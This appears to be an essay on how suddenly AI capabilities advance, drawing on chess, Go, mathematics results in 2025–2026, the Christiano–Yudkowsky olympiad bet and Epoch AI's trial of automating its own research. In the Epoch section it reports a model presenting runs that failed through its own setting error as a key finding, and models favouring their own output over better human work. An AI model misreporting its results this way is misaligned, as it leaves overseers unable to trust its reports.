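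AI Impacts found a jump on this list in 2007 equal to a little over five years of progress at the earlier rate, or about 300 rating points. With that lead, the new program would be expected to score about 84% against the old one. Part of the gain probably came from hardware, since the association moved its tests to faster, four-core computers at about that time. The jump also mattered little outside chess, because programs could already beat every human player.

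### Go

In 2012 the best Go programs were about as strong as good amateurs. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1.

Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, counts AlphaGo as a real break with earlier programs. Christiano was less impressed when he went through the figures with Cotra and Yudkowsky in 2021. He measured strength in "stones", each worth about 230 rating points. A player one stone stronger than an opponent wins about 79% of their games. Programs gained about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years before, and one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. The best human players were only one or two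 stones stronger than that version. By this count, AlphaGo passed them slightly earlier than the trend implied.

Progress departed further from the earlier trend in 2017, when DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself and was about eight stones stronger again. Christiano put it 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate of 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put AlphaGo Zero 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted some years for better hardware and for a rating method that exaggerates gaps between strong programs, and settled on about ten years.

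A ten-year jump just meets AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate one, although this jump built up over several versions. The leading gradualist's own figures therefore show that AI reached the level of the best Go players roughly on trend, then went far past them much faster than the trend predicted. The progress beyond the best players is the part that corresponds to takeoff.

Yudkowsky suspected that someone had searched for a measure that would make AlphaGo seem predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014. Yudkowsky still thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap. Gwern added that the older method, which chose moves by simulating many games, had stalled before AlphaGo and still could not approach human champions in 2021, so the trend continued only because DeepMind had found something new.

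Christiano attributed the surprise of AlphaGo mainly to neglect. Hardly anyone had spent money on Go programs, and DeepMind put far more engineering into its first version than any earlier team had. He expected far fewer such surprises once investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI. This explanation is plausible but easy to give in hindsight, because almost any field looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough. Mathematics is a better test, because by 2025 the richest AI companies were competing in it.

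### Mathematics, year by year

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, recalls that in 2023 the complaint about language models was that they could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024 they could solve hardly any problems from school competitions. Specialised systems were ahead of them. AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs a computer can check, solved four of the six problems at the 2024 olympiad with the help of a companion program for geometry. When general-purpose models tried a similar American contest in 2025, the best of them solved two problems out of six, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*

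That July, experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six olympiad problems, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that this was less of an advance than it looked, because the five problems happened to be no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything AI had managed. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. The olympiad can't measure ability beyond a perfect score.

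Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of math tests run by Epoch AI, and consists of research-level problems. The best AI scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which the newsletter Latent Space described as complete saturation.

By then AI was also working on problems that nobody had solved. Early in 2026 it began to settle questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Patel remembers the usual reaction, which was that perhaps no one had really tried those problems, or that a similar solution was already in print. The doubts did not last long:

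| Date (2026) | Result |
|---|---|
| About October | OpenAI's system solves the Navier–Stokes problem, on the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours |
| By 10 November | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 writes a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours |
| By 12 November | Physicists affirm the computer-checked version of OpenAI's proof of the Yang–Mills problem, on the mathematics of particle physics |
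| 20 November | Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, releases a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| 23 November | Anthropic, and then OpenAI, release proofs of VP ≠ VNP |

People had already proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s. *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (Linford, 2026) describes the new work, which was to write out the proof in enough detail for a machine to verify every step. VP ≠ VNP, which had been open since the late 1970s, states that some formulas with short descriptions need impractically many additions and multiplications to compute.

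The Riemann hypothesis, which limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spaced, had been open since 1859. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note about a proof, but no paper. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. Two organisations that support Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed it the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

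### A jump or a steep slope?

Whether progress looks sudden or gradual depends on the measure. The olympiad results rose in small steps, from four problems to five to six. The FrontierMath score rose from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, but in Epoch AI's model of test scores, a steady rise in ability can produce such a jump because it multiplies the odds of success by the same factor each month. A score of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and 97.6% means odds of about 41 to 1, so the odds grew about 770-fold, doubling roughly every six weeks.

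At this pace, AI would go from solving 10% of such problems to solving 90% in about nine months. The same step on METR's software tasks would take nearly four years at a recent pace. AI therefore improved unusually fast on Tier 4. We can't tell from two scores alone whether the improvement was steady, and the scores are only roughly comparable because Epoch AI revised the problems in between.

Progress on famous math problems looks much more like a jump. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven problems, and over the next 26 years mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. Then AI, or people working with it, solved three in one autumn. At the earlier rate, three solutions would have taken 78 years. But AI Impacts would hesitate to call this a jump, because one earlier solution is too few to establish a trend.

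A threshold can explain why measures of the same systems differ so much. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis that falls slightly short gets no partial credit, just as an aeroplane that could fly nearly to Ireland held no transatlantic record. Steadily improving systems prove no famous theorems until they can solve problems that hard, and then they prove several. Unlike the atomic bomb, AI in mathematics also had weak forerunners. Anyone who followed work on the Erdős problems had some months of warning, although few people would have guessed that the warning would be so short.

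Mathematics also lends some support to Christiano's explanation of Go. Google and OpenAI solved the same five olympiad problems in the same month, and Anthropic and OpenAI released their proofs of VP ≠ VNP one after the other. In this crowded field, no company pulled far ahead of its rivals the way DeepMind had in Go. But progress was still fast, and mathematicians had little time to adjust.

### The olympiad bet

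After months of looking for a prediction on which they differed, Christiano and Yudkowsky made a small bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) describes the bet, which was on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at one of the four olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

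Christiano and Yudkowsky bet credibility instead of money. If we take their probabilities of an AI winning a gold medal as exactly 8% and 16%, Yudkowsky considered it twice as likely, so someone who had trusted the two men equally should now give Yudkowsky twice the weight. Christiano would have gained much less if no AI had won gold, because his 92% for that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's 84%.

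The gold medals of July 2025 came at the last of the four contests, and Yudkowsky won in substance. People still argued over the details, because the formal conditions were strict and the two men had at different times given both the contest itself and the end of 2025 as the deadline. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked for the narrower reading, that the AI must exist before the contest. His forecast about the hardest problem held up, because neither company's model solved it.

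Very little follows from the result. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both thought a gold medal unlikely, and neither had studied the question closely. One commenter proposed raising Yudkowsky's relative weight by 5% instead of doubling it, which would move an even split of trust to about 51 to 49. Christiano largely agreed that doubling was too much to ask of other people. A medal was also a noisy measure, because solving four problems is enough for gold in some years, some problems that are hard for people can be solved by brute calculation, and AI had four attempts.

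The bet was also mostly about dates. Christiano had said that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to around 40%. An early medal would surprise someone who expected slow progress, but AI could reach it as easily through smooth progress as through a sudden jump.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came before any surge in world output. By the odds the two men gave in 2021, this is also weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, if a proof by a mathematician and Claude together counts as AI's. It isn't fully separate evidence, because both results partly reflect how early AI became good at mathematics.

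### Will AI research go the way of mathematics?

Patel thinks the same thing is about to happen to AI research. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and possibly within months. He changed his mind mainly because of the speed of progress in mathematics.

When AI solves mathematical problems, it is extremely persistent and can connect ideas from fields that few people know equally well. Patel thinks AI research rewards the same strengths. His example is the Transformer, which his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues could have been invented two years earlier because the main ingredients were already known. A tireless system that tried many combinations of known ideas might have found it.

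Toby Ord objects that proof is only part of mathematics, and that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new areas of study. Patel accepts this, and agrees that AI has done best at tasks such as finding counterexamples. But he argues that AI solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability, and that AI developers need it even less than mathematicians do. While a mathematician wants to understand why something is true, a developer mainly wants a method that makes training cheaper or models better, and will use one that nobody understands.

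This is a strong reply to Ord, but it leaves out how much AI's success in mathematics depends on easy checking. Suppose an AI finds a correct proof in only one attempt out of 1,000. If Lean rejects every wrong attempt, 5,000 tries give the AI a better than 99% chance of at least one proof, and nobody has to read the failures. If the checker wrongly accepted 1% of bad attempts, the same 5,000 tries would yield about 5 correct proofs and 50 false ones, and a person would have to sort them out. So a slightly flawed checker can make an unreliable system nearly useless at a task where perfect checking would make it superhuman.

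Even in mathematics, people can't easily follow everything a computer has checked. OpenAI's written Yang–Mills proof is 1,147 pages long, and the company had not released it when the physicists affirmed the Lean version. Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026) takes this as a sign that checking is becoming the bottleneck.

AI research lies between mathematics and ordinary work. Developers can check many of its results by computer, so Patel's comparison has some force, but these checks take more resources and are less certain than checking a proof in Lean. A failed proof wastes only the computing power used to write and check it, whereas a failed training method can waste a whole training run. The comparison is strongest for small experiments that need little computing power and weakest for decisions that commit most of a company's chips.

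Patel also cites figures from inside the companies. Anthropic reported that by August Claude was leading more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to over $7,000 worth during the summer. These figures show how fast researchers are handing over work, but not how good the work is.

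### Work without an answer key

Epoch AI has tested the quality directly, partly on AI research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) describe giving six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research, running experiments and designing graphics. They graded the results by the standards they apply to human staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely hand the task over. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

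One of Astra's failures is closely relevant to Patel's argument. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A person had to notice the mistake, whereas Lean would have immediately rejected a comparable one in a proof.

The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at ones that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to copy, but it produced a graph so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch AI's own designer made a simple one.

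The November round that Hong reported included newer models, and no model met the staff standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score roughly the same on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

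They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This may be the most serious problem for Patel's forecast, because an AI that can't recognise better work can't replace a proof checker. It can make thousands of attempts, but it won't reliably pick out the good one.

In the same month that Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, no Claude model could do an Epoch AI researcher's ordinary tasks to the required standard. Office work has so far changed much less suddenly than mathematics, so a forecaster who generalized from either one would have been wrong about the other.

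The scores don't show how far away automation is. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% may reflect success on the easier requirements, with the hardest still unmet. On the other hand, work has to meet every requirement, so AI's success rate on a whole task can rise quickly near the end, as it does for jobs with many steps. If a task has 20 independent requirements and AI meets each one 82% of the time, it gets everything right in about 2% of attempts. At 97%, it would do so in about 54%. Epoch AI has already dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.
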